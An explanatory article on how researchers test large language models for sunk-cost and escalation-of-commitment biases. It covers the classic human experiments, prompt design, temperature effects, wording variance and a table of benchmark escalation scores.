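# Testing large language models for sunk-cost and escalation-of-commitment biases

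## What sunk-cost and escalation tests measure

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has spent and cannot recover. The sunk-cost effect is a greater tendency to continue with something because of that past spending, when the future costs and benefits are the same. Escalation of commitment is the related tendency to continue or increase investment in a failing course of action, typically one that the decision-maker chose. Psychologists and management researchers have studied both in people since the 1970s, mostly with vignettes, short written scenarios that end in a choice or a rating. More recently, researchers have given the same scenarios, and some new ones, to large language models to find out whether a model that handles budgets or long tasks will keep investing in a failing course because of past spending, as people do.

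Tests for sunk-cost bias and escalation of commitment vary different factors, though writers often use the two terms interchangeably. A sunk-cost test compares a decision-maker who has already spent something with one who has not. An escalation test usually keeps the past spending the same and changes who made the first decision, the subject or somebody else. A person or a model could show either bias without the other.

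### Why past spending drops out

Suppose a firm has spent $9 million on a $10 million project, and the last $1 million will finish it. If the finished project will return $1.5 million, the firm loses $9 million by stopping and $8.5 million by continuing. Continuing is better by $0.5 million, even though the project loses money overall. If the finished project will return only $0.8 million, the firm still loses $9 million by stopping but loses $9.2 million by continuing, so it should stop.

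The 9 million appears on both sides of each comparison and cancels. If S is the past spending, c the remaining cost and R the return, continuing leaves the firm with R − c − S and stopping leaves it with −S. The difference is R − c, whatever S was. If the last million could earn something elsewhere, that amount is also subtracted from the difference. Economists call this deciding on the margin. Heath (1995) treats weighing future costs against future benefits and ignoring what is past as one of the most basic principles of economics.

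The same reasoning applies when the return is uncertain. If the return will be 1.5 million with probability p and 0.8 million otherwise, the expected return is 0.8 + 0.7p million, and the last million is worth spending when p is above 2/7, or about 29%. S still does not appear in the formula, so it can matter only if it changes the firm's estimate of p. This possibility complicates many of the published tests.

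### Theatre tickets and a radar-blank plane

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested the idea at a theater box office. They randomly assigned the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets for the Ohio University Theater to pay the full price of 15 dollars or to get 2 or 7 dollars off. The buyers had said they wanted a season ticket before they learned of any discount, so the three groups should have been equally interested in plays. The researchers excluded six people who were buying as couples, which left 54. They used colour-coded ticket stubs to track who attended which plays.

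Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, against 3.32 for buyers with the small discount and 3.29 for those with the large one. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly (2.28 tickets at full price, 2.18 at the large discount). This is a good experiment because people made real choices over months, but the evidence is weaker than you might expect from its fame. The two first-half comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold only on one-tailed tests, which count differences in the predicted direction alone. In the overall analysis, ticket price had no significant effect, and only the half of the season did.

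The vignettes gave much larger effects. In the best known, the student is president of an airline that has invested 10 million dollars in a research project to build a plane that conventional radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, another firm starts selling such a plane that is faster and more economical. Asked whether to invest the last 10% of the funds, 41 of 48 students (85%) said yes. A second group read a version with no past investment, in which an employee suggests spending the last million dollars of the research budget on the same plane, with the same competitor. Only 10 of 60 (17%) said yes.

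Arkes and Blumer worried that students in the second version might have pictured an inferior plane because it cost only one million dollars, so they reran that version with a price of 10 million. Again, 10 of 60 students said yes. This addresses the concern about quality, but the vignette still can't separate the effect of past spending from that of being close to completion. In the first version, a million dollars buys a finished plane because nine-tenths of the work is already done.

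Arkes and Blumer also told the story in the third person, about "Acme Airlines", and 37 of 58 students wanted to finish the plane, significantly fewer than the 41 of 48 who wanted to when they imagined being the president themselves. This drop is weak evidence that personal involvement strengthens the effect, because the share of yeses also fell in the version without past investment, to 2 of 37. The gap between the versions with and without past investment was therefore 58 points instead of 69, and with samples this small, a difference of about 10 points is well within chance. Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about involvement.

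Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions shows why a sunk-cost test needs a comparison version in which nothing has been paid. Students imagined that they had paid 100 dollars for a ski trip to Michigan and 50 dollars for one to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. The trips fell on the same weekend and neither ticket could be returned. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer counted this as a sunk-cost effect because economic theory predicts that nobody would choose the trip they expected to enjoy less. They later told other students that they had won a free trip to either place, worth 100 dollars for Michigan or 50 dollars for Wisconsin, and 44 of 86 (51%) chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer ran this version to study personal involvement, but it also works as a control, and on that reading the sunk-cost effect is 3 percentage points. Perhaps students in both groups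 took the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

### Staw's investment task

The standard escalation experiment comes from Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played a company's financial executive. The company's earnings are falling, and its directors have decided to put an extra 10 million dollars of research money into one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. The student then sees how both divisions performed over the next five years and divides another 20 million dollars between them. The experimenter records how much of the 20 million goes to the division that received the first 10 million.

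Staw varied two features, which made four groups, or cells. The first was whether the student or another executive had made the first decision, with half the cases in each condition (the responsibility manipulation). The second was whether the division that got the money had recovered while the other declined, or the reverse. Students committed the most money to the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

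Giving money to the failing division may be reasonable, because students aren't told what a further million would earn in either division, and research money may well do the most good in a struggling one. Who made the first investment should not affect the choice, since the divisions' figures are the same either way. The comparison that can reveal the bias is therefore among students who saw bad results, between those who made the first investment themselves and those for whom somebody else made it. Comparing bad results with good ones shows only how strongly people respond to performance.

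Even the diagnostic comparison has a weakness, because people who choose a division tend to have already liked it better, while people who inherit a choice may not have. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023) describes earlier work by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in which this initial preference accounted for the whole effect of responsibility. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues found that initial preference had only a small positive effect, which they judged too weak to replace responsibility as the explanation. The same meta-analysis found no difference between studies in which people made the first choice themselves and studies that assigned it to them. Doerflinger and colleagues point out that this is also a problem for the responsibility account, since people who made the choice themselves should feel more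 responsible for it.

### How well the human effects hold up

Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies and found that past spending of money and time was associated with escalation. However, direct attempts to replicate Staw's experiment have been less successful than one would expect for such a famous result.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of Staw's vignette to 365 people, about one and a half times as many as in the original study. Participants put more money into the division that was doing well. Responsibility for the first decision had no detectable effect, either alone or in combination with bad results. The one change in procedure was that Białek and colleagues did not ask responsible participants to justify their first decision in writing, as Staw had. Anyone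 who thinks self-justification drives the effect can reasonably object to this omission. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. The open-science group FORRT lists one failed replication (the Polish one) and one with mixed results in its replication record, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

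Older results support the same conclusion. In *Escalation bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) ran seven comparisons on advertising and product design with 365 subjects and found little evidence of escalation. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results do contribute to escalation, but that it can occur without them.

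Sunk-cost vignettes seem to be better supported. *Wronging past rights* (Meyers, Białek, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2019) found in preregistered experiments that people were more willing to continue a fruitless and immoral course of action once someone had sunk costs into it. The effect may not hold when choices have real consequences. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the opposite effect in a behavioural task.

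Real money does not always remove the bias, though. Doerflinger and colleagues had people play a poker-like card game against a computer for a bonus. At each step, a player could pay to reveal another card or quit and keep the remaining points. Players paid to continue more often when they had made the earlier bets themselves than when they had taken over bets made by the computer. This held in all three experiments, and in two of them it held even when the comparison was with rounds in which an algorithm had placed the earlier bets optimally. Players who had taken over bets had the opposite problem and tended to quit hands that were worth playing. So one needs to know the odds to tell whether continuing more often is a mistake.

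Tests of language models therefore have no fixed human figure to use for comparison. A model that gives more money to the better division, regardless of who made the first choice, is not obviously more rational than people, because 365 people did roughly the same in 2021.

### When it is reasonable to continue

A test measures a bias only if the subject has no good reason to treat the two versions differently. Three such reasons come up often.

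The most obvious good reason to continue is a low remaining cost. Finishing even a bad project can be the right choice late on, as in the example above, where spending one more million brings in 1.5 million. The plane vignette gives no revenue figure, so a student who guesses that even a second-best plane would earn back its last million has made no mistake. An experimenter can fix this by stating the remaining cost and the revenue it will bring, with the same figures in both versions.

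Past spending can also carry information. A firm that has completed nine-tenths of a project has usually learned that it can be built, and a board that approved 9 million presumably saw promise in it. Arkes and Blumer asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those who read that the company had already invested gave an average estimate of 41.0 out of 100, compared with 34.0 among those who read the other version. Arkes and Blumer call the higher figure inflated, but admit that they do not know whether it leads people to continue or follows from their decision to continue. Either way, such differences in belief can justify different choices. In the earlier example, someone who puts the chance of the good return at 25% should stop, since the expected return is 0.975 million, while someone who puts it at 35% should continue, since it is 1.045 million. Similarly,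 the longer someone waits for a bus, the more likely it is to come, so continuing to wait is not clear evidence of the bias.

Carrying on can also protect a decision maker's reputation. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, who rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident if they carried on after a prior investment than if they pulled out. Without a prior investment, the pattern reversed. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, report from three experiments with 3,888 people that others trust those who escalate. If a manager will lose colleagues' confidence by quitting, that loss is a future consequence and should count in the decision. Similarly, a prompt that tells a model its job depends on the outcome changes the stakes as well as the level of responsibility.

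Inherited decisions may also be a poor baseline in escalation tests. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments on how people respond to costs that others have sunk. In one of his cases, as Białek and colleagues retell it, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time and money into it. If costs sunk by others also influence people, the difference between own and inherited decisions will understate how much past investment matters.

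### Giving the test to a model

The procedure for a language model is simple. The experimenter writes a treatment version, with the past investment, and a control version that differs only in lacking it, and sends each to the model many times. Every run is a fresh conversation, so no earlier answer can influence a later one. Then one counts how often the model chose to continue:

effect = share continuing in treatment − share continuing in control

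If the subject allocates money, as in Staw's task, researchers report the average amount instead of the share. For example, in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran each of Staw's four conditions 500 times on OpenAI's o4-mini.

The repetition is necessary because a model's answers vary. At each step the model scores every possible next word, and the program turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the top score. If the answer is a single word, "continue" or "stop", the probability of continuing at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)), where g is the score for "continue" minus the score for "stop". Low temperatures push this probability towards 0 or 1, and at temperature zero the program always picks the higher-scoring word.

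The sampling temperature can make an effect vanish or grow. Suppose g is 1.5 in the treatment version and 0.5 in the control. At temperature 1 the model continues in 82% and 62% of runs, an effect of 20 points. At temperature zero it continues in every run of both versions, so there is no effect. If g is instead 0.5 and −0.5, the effect is 24 points at temperature 1 (62% against 38%) and 100 points at temperature zero (100% against 0%). The model's underlying leaning is the same at both temperatures, so a result reported without its temperature is hard to interpret.

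Running one model 500 times on the same story is a bit like asking one person the same question 500 times and wiping their memory in between, so it is not equivalent to testing 500 people. More runs give a more precise estimate of how that model responds to that wording, but they can't show whether the effect would survive a different wording. Testing that requires many vignettes.

Here are four results one might get from 100 runs of each version. The numbers are invented.

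| Result | Continue, with past investment | Continue, without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 62 | 30 | +32 points |
| Null | 45 | 44 | +1 point |
| Reversed | 20 | 45 | −25 points |
| Floor | 1 | 0 | +1 point |

The positive result shows the human bias. With 100 runs per condition, its margin of error is about 13 points, so the effect is clear but its size is only roughly known. The null result has a margin of about 14 points, which rules out an effect as large as the one in the first row but not one of 10 points.

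A reversed effect is a shift in the direction opposite to the human bias. In an escalation test, it would mean cutting funds more sharply after one's own bad decision than after somebody else's. A model that abandons a sound project because it has already spent money on it still breaks the marginal rule, since past spending should not count for or against a project, though a reversal will sometimes leave the model with more money. Detecting a reversal also requires a comparison group. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) used only the cell of Staw's design in which the subject is responsible and the results are bad. Some participants cut the failing division's funds and others split the money about evenly. That shows no escalation, but without the other cells it is impossible to tell whether responsibility made those participants harsher,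 softer or neither.

The floor row has the same effect as the null row but a different meaning. When almost no subjects continue in either version, the test cannot show whether past spending would have mattered in a closer case. The same is true when nearly all of them continue. The plane vignette is prone to floor results because a rival already sells a better product, and a subject that refuses to build inferior planes will refuse in both versions. The remedy is to adjust the future payoffs until about half of the subjects continue in the control version, and only then add the past investment. Because the effect alone does not distinguish these cases, anyone reporting it should also report the two rates behind it.

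A model may also show no sunk-cost effect on a famous vignette because of contamination, meaning that its training data included the test or descriptions of it and its results. In people, at least, knowing about sunk costs seems to do little to prevent the bias. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski question to 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester in both their textbook and their lectures, and 20 chose the more expensive, less enjoyable trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

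## Classic sunk-cost questions put to chat models, and how wording changes the answer

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and researchers soon began giving it and its successors the questions that psychologists had used on people. The early findings conflicted. In *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making*, Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz (2024) cite experiments in which ChatGPT answered questions testing several classic biases much as people do. They also cite work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 avoided more of these errors, especially when the prompt told them to reason step by step. *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, published in Manufacturing and Service Operations Management, used standard decision-bias questions to test whether ChatGPT makes biased decisions as people do. These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because companies have replaced the models several times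 since. The weaknesses in how researchers worded the questions are still relevant, though, and a question about a casino shows them clearly.

### A losing gambler

Saeedi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, all released in 2024. They covered nine biases, and for the sunk-cost effect they asked whether to stay at a casino table after losing money. The prompts told the model to act as "a human participating in a social experiment", explain its reasoning and pick one of two options. The researchers labelled an answer "elaborate" if it used detailed statistical reasoning and "intuitive" if it relied on a rule of thumb.

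Gemma 2 did better on sunk cost than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, though GPT-4o also tended to give elaborate answers. Llama 3.1 did worst across the nine biases and often contradicted itself. In several cases it wrote "The answer is A" and then gave reasons for choosing B. It is unclear how to score such a reply, since the letter and the reasoning support different options.

It's also not obvious that the casino question has a correct answer. A 10-dollar bet on red at a European roulette table wins 18 times in 37, so it loses about 27 cents on average, whether the gambler is 200 dollars down or has just arrived. If money is all that matters, both gamblers should leave. But most people who visit casinos know that the odds favour the house, and they accept a small expected loss as the price of an evening out. For them, staying can be reasonable whatever has happened so far.

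Gambling losses also differ from the sunk costs in a business vignette because they leave the gambler with less to spend. Someone who came with 300 dollars and has lost 200 has a good reason to be careful with the last 100. A losing poker player may also have learned that the others at the table are better. In both cases the loss is a legitimate reason to leave, so a model that considered it would not be making the mistake the question is meant to detect.

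More importantly, the casino question, like the ski-trip question, needs a control version, in which the gambler has just sat down. Suppose a model recommends leaving in 90% of runs when the gambler has lost money and in 100% when the gambler has just sat down. That model shows a 10-point sunk-cost effect despite its high score. Saeedi and colleagues repeated identical prompts for each bias, so their scores cannot be used to detect such an effect. Gemma 2 may have done well only because it advises against gambling more often than the other two models do, whether or not the gambler has lost money.

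The assigned role also makes the answers harder to interpret. A model that imitates a typical human participant well should reproduce typical human biases, so an "intuitive" answer might be a good imitation rather than a mistake. Saeedi and colleagues seem to waver on this. They suggest that Gemma 2's higher sunk-cost score shows closer alignment with human-like reasoning, although the model got that score by avoiding a human error.

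### Eleven biases and eight models

In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, published in the journal *Electronics*, Pagliaro (2026) used a better design, testing eight models for eleven biases with a control and a treatment prompt for each bias. Pagliaro's Bias Strength Index scores how strongly a model shows each bias. According to Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the sunk-cost effect was weak to negligible in all eight models.

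Pagliaro also separated the statistical uncertainty in these measurements, which comes from run-to-run variation in a model's answers, from the uncertainty due to prompt formulation, since the same question in different words can produce a different effect. Bose reports that prompt formulation was the larger source of uncertainty for most of the eleven biases.

This affected which biases Pagliaro could call real. Many effects of a reasonable size failed a conservative test of whether they held up across the different wordings. The same effects were statistically significant in a mixed-effects analysis of the individual trials, which uses every run as a data point but accounts for some runs being related. The trial-level analysis alone would therefore suggest many more biases than the test across wordings.

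Bose ran a separate sunk-cost test on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B and got an even clearer null result. Bose varied the story, the persona and whether the prompt named the experiment, with 160 responses in each condition. The difference between the versions with and without past investment was zero in nine of the twelve conditions and never more than 1.9 percentage points. Bose puts the human effect at about 35 points.

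However, the wording of Bose's prompts probably explains much of this. They included statements that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so a model could recommend stopping just by repeating the prompt. The radar-blank plane vignette also makes the project look bad, but it leaves the reader to decide whether the last million is worth spending. In Bose's test, a mention of past spending did not override explicit advice to stop. We can infer little from this about what the model would do in a close case, where the floor effect would not hide a difference.

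### Five wordings of one question

An invented example shows how the test across wordings and the trial-level analysis can disagree. A project needs another $1 million, after which it is equally likely to return $2 million or nothing. The expected return equals the $1 million still to be spent, so neither continuing nor stopping is a mistake. A model without the bias should therefore continue equally often whether or not money has already been spent.

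A researcher writes this scenario in five ways, each with a control and a treatment version, and runs every version 1,000 times. The whole prompt differs between wordings, but the table shows only the sentence about past spending.

| Sentence in the treatment version | Continue, with past investment | Continue, without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. You have already put 9 million dollars into this project. | 63% | 45% | +18 points |
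| B. Spending to date is 9 million dollars. | 56% | 50% | +6 points |
| C. The company cannot recover the 9 million dollars it has spent. | 48% | 52% | −4 points |
| D. The company has spent 9 million of its 10-million-dollar budget. | 58% | 47% | +11 points |
| E. The accounts show 9 million dollars of past costs, now written off. | 48% | 49% | −1 point |

All five sentences could describe the same project. With 1,000 runs of each version, each effect has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Someone who tested only wording A would report a large sunk-cost effect, while someone who tested only C would report no clear effect.

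Now suppose both people increase their runs to 100,000 per version and get the same percentages. The margin of error falls to 0.44 points. The person using wording A can now put the effect between 17.6 and 18.4 points, while the person using wording C has a statistically significant reversed effect, between −4.4 and −3.6 points. Each has measured the effect of their own wording precisely, but their results conflict more clearly than before, because running one wording more often doesn't show how the model responds to another.

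The formula for the uncertainty of the average makes the same point. Let k be the number of wordings and n the number of runs per version. Let τ² be the variance of the true effect from one wording to another, and σ² the variance that comes from comparing a single treatment run with a single control run. Then

variance of the average effect = τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

Increasing n shrinks only the last term. In the table, the average effect is 6 points and the variance of the five effects is 79.5. Run-to-run sampling accounts for about 5 of that, which leaves about 74.5 for differences in wording. The variance of the average is therefore 74.5/5 + 5/5, or 15.9, which gives a standard error of 4.0 points. With only five wordings, the 95% margin of error is 2.78 standard errors, or about 11 points, so the average effect across wordings could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to +17 points.

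Ten times as many runs would reduce that margin only from 11.1 to 10.8 points. Spreading the original 10,000 runs over 50 wordings, with 100 runs of each version, would reduce it to about 3.2 points if the new wordings varied as much as the old ones.

By contrast, pooling all 5,000 treatment runs and all 5,000 control runs, regardless of wording, gives an effect of 6 points with a margin of only 2, which looks like strong evidence of a bias. Pagliaro's mixed-effects analysis is more careful than simple pooling, but it also gains precision from the large number of runs, which is probably why it found effects that the conservative test did not.

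The right analysis depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that sends a model the same template for every funding decision should test that template thousands of times, because the model's answers to other wordings don't matter to it. A researcher who claims that a model has a sunk-cost bias is making a claim about wordings nobody has tried, so the analysis has to account for variation between wordings.

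The conservative test, however, has low power. With five wordings, the average effect must be at least 1.24 times the standard deviation between wordings to pass at the usual 5% level. A real bias that varies a lot with phrasing will often fail, so the biases that failed Pagliaro's conservative test may still be real.

Null results also depend on the choice of wordings. If the researcher in the example had written only B, C and E, the average effect would have been a third of a point, and the model would have looked unbiased. A small average can mean that past spending hardly matters in any wording, that positive and negative effects cancel, or that the model refuses to continue in every version. The weak sunk-cost scores in Pagliaro's eight models are therefore good evidence against a large bias that appears regardless of wording, but weaker evidence that no reasonable wording would produce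 one.

It's also hard to define a fair sample of wordings, since nobody has a list of all the ways to describe a failing project. A researcher who writes five paraphrases in one afternoon will probably write similar sentences, and so underestimate how much the model's answers vary with wording.

### What counts as the same question

A new wording is useful for this purpose only if it leaves the facts unchanged, which is harder than it sounds. Saeedi and colleagues ran into this problem with a question on framing, the tendency to answer differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. They asked models whether they would support an experimental medicine that would save 300 of 800 patients, and whether they would support one that would kill 500 of 800. GPT-4o gave contradictory answers in 57% of cases, Gemma 2 in 74% and Llama 3.1 in 85%.

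Saeedi and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent, but a medicine that kills 500 patients differs from one that fails to save them, because some of the patients it killed might have lived without treatment. A model that supported one medicine and rejected the other may simply have read both descriptions carefully.

Sunk-cost questions are open to the same mistake. A reader can infer how much work remains from "the project is 90% complete", but not from "the company has spent 90% of the budget", since projects often run over budget. Wording D above has a mild form of this problem, because a reader may take it to mean that the project is nearly finished. "You have invested 9 million dollars" also assigns responsibility for the decision, while "the company has invested 9 million dollars" leaves open who chose the project. If the effect differs between these wordings, the model may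 be responding to completion or responsibility rather than to an irrelevant choice of words. Stating the remaining cost, the chance of success and the decision-maker in every version prevents a rewording from changing them by accident.

Adding such details may change the size of a bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, not including sunk cost, and collected more than 2.8 million responses. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9%, but made one worse. So we can't assume that a vague prompt exaggerates a bias, or correct for vagueness by subtracting a fixed amount.

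Text that comes before the question can also affect the measured bias. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models for nine biases, which did not include sunk cost or escalation. An earlier user message containing biased reasoning increased the measured bias in six of the models, and even a neutral earlier message changed it in all eight.

### Advice on designing the prompts

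In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) offer eight recommendations for experiments of this kind. They reviewed 12 published papers that used language models as experimental subjects and found little agreement on basic choices such as temperature and answer format. They then tested some of their recommendations on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

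In one set of tests, the model divided 100 points between two accounts over 25 rounds, with exchange rates that changed each round. This shows whether its choices are rational in the economist's sense, meaning consistent with pursuing some stable goal. The other set used well-known games about sharing money, contributing to a common pool and taking risks. Neither set included a sunk-cost question, so how far the findings apply to sunk-cost bias is a matter of judgement.

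They advise leaving personas out unless the research needs them. In their tests, assigning personas such as an occupation significantly changed the models' preferences but not their rationality. Bose gives a more extreme example from an experiment on returning favours, where a scripted partner did or didn't do the model a favour before asking for something costly. gpt-oss-120B agreed every time when its persona was described as warm and cooperative, and almost never when it was described as skeptical and independent-minded. The favour made no difference under either persona, so the experiment could no longer detect the effect it was designed to measure.

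This advice is awkward for sunk-cost tests because many of the classic vignettes already contain a persona. In the plane vignette, the reader imagines being president of an airline, and a model's answer may reflect how its training data portrays airline presidents. The third-person version about Acme Airlines avoids this. A researcher could give a model both versions, each with its own control, to see whether the sunk-cost effect depends on the role.

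Wang and colleagues also recommend open-ended answers over multiple choice where the task allows. They argue that a list of options may lead the model to draw on similar questions in its training data, or hint at what the experimenter is looking for. When they switched from open-ended answers to multiple choice, the two smaller models' answers became less rational, and all four models gave significantly different answers in about half of the games. An open-ended sunk-cost question would ask how much of the remaining budget to spend on the project. It could also show when a model cuts a project's funding without abandoning it, which a yes-or-no question would miss.

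When an experiment has several questions, they recommend asking them one at a time and keeping the earlier exchanges in the conversation. Putting all the questions in a single prompt made the two smaller models less rational but did not affect GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. In a sunk-cost test, this could mean letting the model make the first investment in one message and showing it the bad result in the next, instead of describing both in one paragraph. A model that has made the first choice itself may treat it differently from one that only reads about it.

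For complicated tasks, Wang and colleagues suggest worked examples and comprehension questions. This is sensible in general but risky in sunk-cost tests. A question such as "How much will it cost to finish the project?" directs the model's attention to the remaining cost, which is what an unbiased decision-maker should consider. If the question comes before the choice, it could remove the bias the researcher is trying to measure. It would be safer to ask it afterwards or in separate runs.

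They advise using the provider's default temperature, partly because earlier studies found no significant differences in behaviour between temperatures. This is convenient for testing one model but causes problems when comparing models, because the defaults differ. They list 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3. The leaning that produced a 24-point effect at temperature 1 in the earlier example would produce a 68-point effect at 0.3. Someone using the defaults could therefore report that one model was almost three times as biased as another with the same leaning.

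The recommended way to choose a sample size is the usual one in experimental economics, which is to decide how small an effect the experiment should be able to detect and calculate how many observations that requires. Wang and colleagues count each run with a fresh memory as an independent observation. This is fine for estimating the response to one prompt, but it greatly overstates the precision of conclusions about the model in general, as the five-wording example shows. Researchers who want to draw such conclusions should calculate how many wordings they need as well as how many runs.

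Finally, Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how many answers were invalid, which only four of the 12 papers they reviewed had done. Invalid answers include refusals and long explanations that never reach a decision. Most researchers discard them and keep running the model until they have enough valid ones. This is harmless if invalid answers are equally common in the treatment and control versions and unrelated to the choice, but otherwise it can create a false effect. Suppose a model would continue in 40 of 100 runs of each version, but in the treatment version it replaces 20 of its 60 "stop" answers with a statement that it can't give financial advice. Among the valid answers, it continues in 40 of 80 treatment runs (50%) and 40 of 100 control runs (40%), which looks like a 10-point sunk-cost effect.

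In Bose's experiment on dividing points between groups, gpt-oss-120B refused to answer in up to 23.8% of runs, and the refusal rate varied a great deal between conditions. Bose almost missed this because the software, which searched for apologies with straight apostrophes, at first recorded the model's curly-apostrophe refusals as formatting errors.

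## Benchmarks across many models, and whether size matters

Pagliaro tested eight models, which is too few to say much about whether larger models are more or less prone to a bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 30 biases, including escalation of commitment. The models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training and the usual measure of its size.

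### Two hundred managers

To get many different business scenarios without writing them all, the researchers took 25 industry groups and had OpenAI's GPT-4o name eight manager positions in each and invent a decision for each manager. In one of the resulting 200 scenarios, a clinical operations manager at a pharmaceutical company has early Phase 2 results and must decide whether to go ahead with Phase 3 trials. For each bias, the researchers wrote a control and a treatment template with gaps, which GPT-4o filled in to suit each scenario. With five tests per scenario, there are 1,000 tests for each bias.

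In the escalation test, the model reads about a past decision, then reads evidence that the decision should have gone the other way. It then rates its intention to change the decision on an 11-point scale from 0% to 100%. The test attributes the decision to the model in one version and to an independent person in the other. The model answers each version in a separate conversation.

An invented item for the clinical manager might read, "You started the Phase 3 trial last year, and new data suggest that the drug barely works." In the other version, a colleague started the trial. A model shows escalation of commitment if its stated intention to reverse the decision is 80% when the colleague made it but only 60% when the model did.

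This test varies only who made the decision, so any money the story mentions stays the same. It manipulates responsibility, as Staw did, but only in cases with bad results. A model could score zero on it and still have a strong sunk-cost effect, because neither version removes the past investment.

The model never makes the first choice, so an initial preference can't explain a difference between the two versions, as it could in Staw's experiment. But telling the model "you decided this" in one sentence is a weak way to create responsibility.

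A model can also have legitimate reasons to treat a colleague's decision differently from its own, and the template doesn't rule these out. It may hesitate to overturn a colleague's decision because it isn't sure it has the authority, which would lower its rating in that version and hide some escalation. It may also assume it had good reasons for its own decision that the story leaves out, which would look like escalation without being a mistake.

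The 1,000 escalation tests are also less varied than their number suggests. They cover different industries and jobs, but all come from one pair of templates, so they are in effect one way of asking the question. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic, but only ten of the 300 were escalation tests.

### How two ratings become a score

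Most of the tests in the benchmark use this formula:

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the answer to the control version and a₂ is the answer to the treatment version. The factor k is +1 or −1 and sets the direction. According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which reuses some of these tests with varying amounts of reasoning, a positive score always means a shift in the direction in which humans shift.

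In the escalation test, Malberg and colleagues call the version with the model's own decision the control, the reverse of what most readers would expect. Humans with this bias are less inclined to change their own decisions, so a₁ is smaller than a₂, and k must be −1 for the score to be positive.

If the answers are numbered from 1 (0%) to 11 (100%), a model that picks 7 for its own decision and 9 for the colleague's scores −(7 − 9)/9, or 0.22. A model that picks 9 for its own and 7 for the colleague's scores −0.22, which is a reversed effect.

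Because the formula divides by the larger answer, the same gap gives a higher score at the low end of the scale. A model that picks 1 and 3 also has a gap of two steps, but its score is 0.67, three times as high. If the numbering started at 0, the same answers would be 0 and 2, and the score would be 1. The score is therefore not a percentage-point difference.

The score also doesn't measure how willing the model was to change course. A model scores zero whether it picks 11 in both versions or 1 in both. Every test includes evidence that the decision was wrong, so many models may pick a number near the top of the scale in both versions, a floor effect that can't be detected from the score alone.

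### Escalation scores by model

The table gives the scores, model sizes and release months from the later version by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025). Where a developer has not disclosed a model's size, the figure is a rumour.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Released in 2024 | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | September | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | September | 0.00 |
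| Phi-3.5 | 4.2 | September | 0.03 |
| WizardLM-2 7B | 7 | April | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | July | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | July | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 (rumoured) | July | 0.17 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 (rumoured) | March | 0.10 |
| Mistral Small | 22 | September | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 | July | 0.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30 (rumoured) | September | 0.11 |
| Yi-Large | 34 | June | 0.02 |
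| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | July | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 | September | 0.04 |
| Mistral Large | 123 | July | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 175 (rumoured) | January | 0.12 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 | April | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 200 (rumoured) | August | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 200 (rumoured) | September | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | July | 0.09 |

Escalation averages 0.07, which ranks it 20th of the 30 biases. The framing effect averages 0.41, and anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, averages 0.39. A model would get GPT-4o's score of 0.12 if it picked option 9 for a colleague's decision and about 7.9 for its own, a difference of about 11 percentage points.

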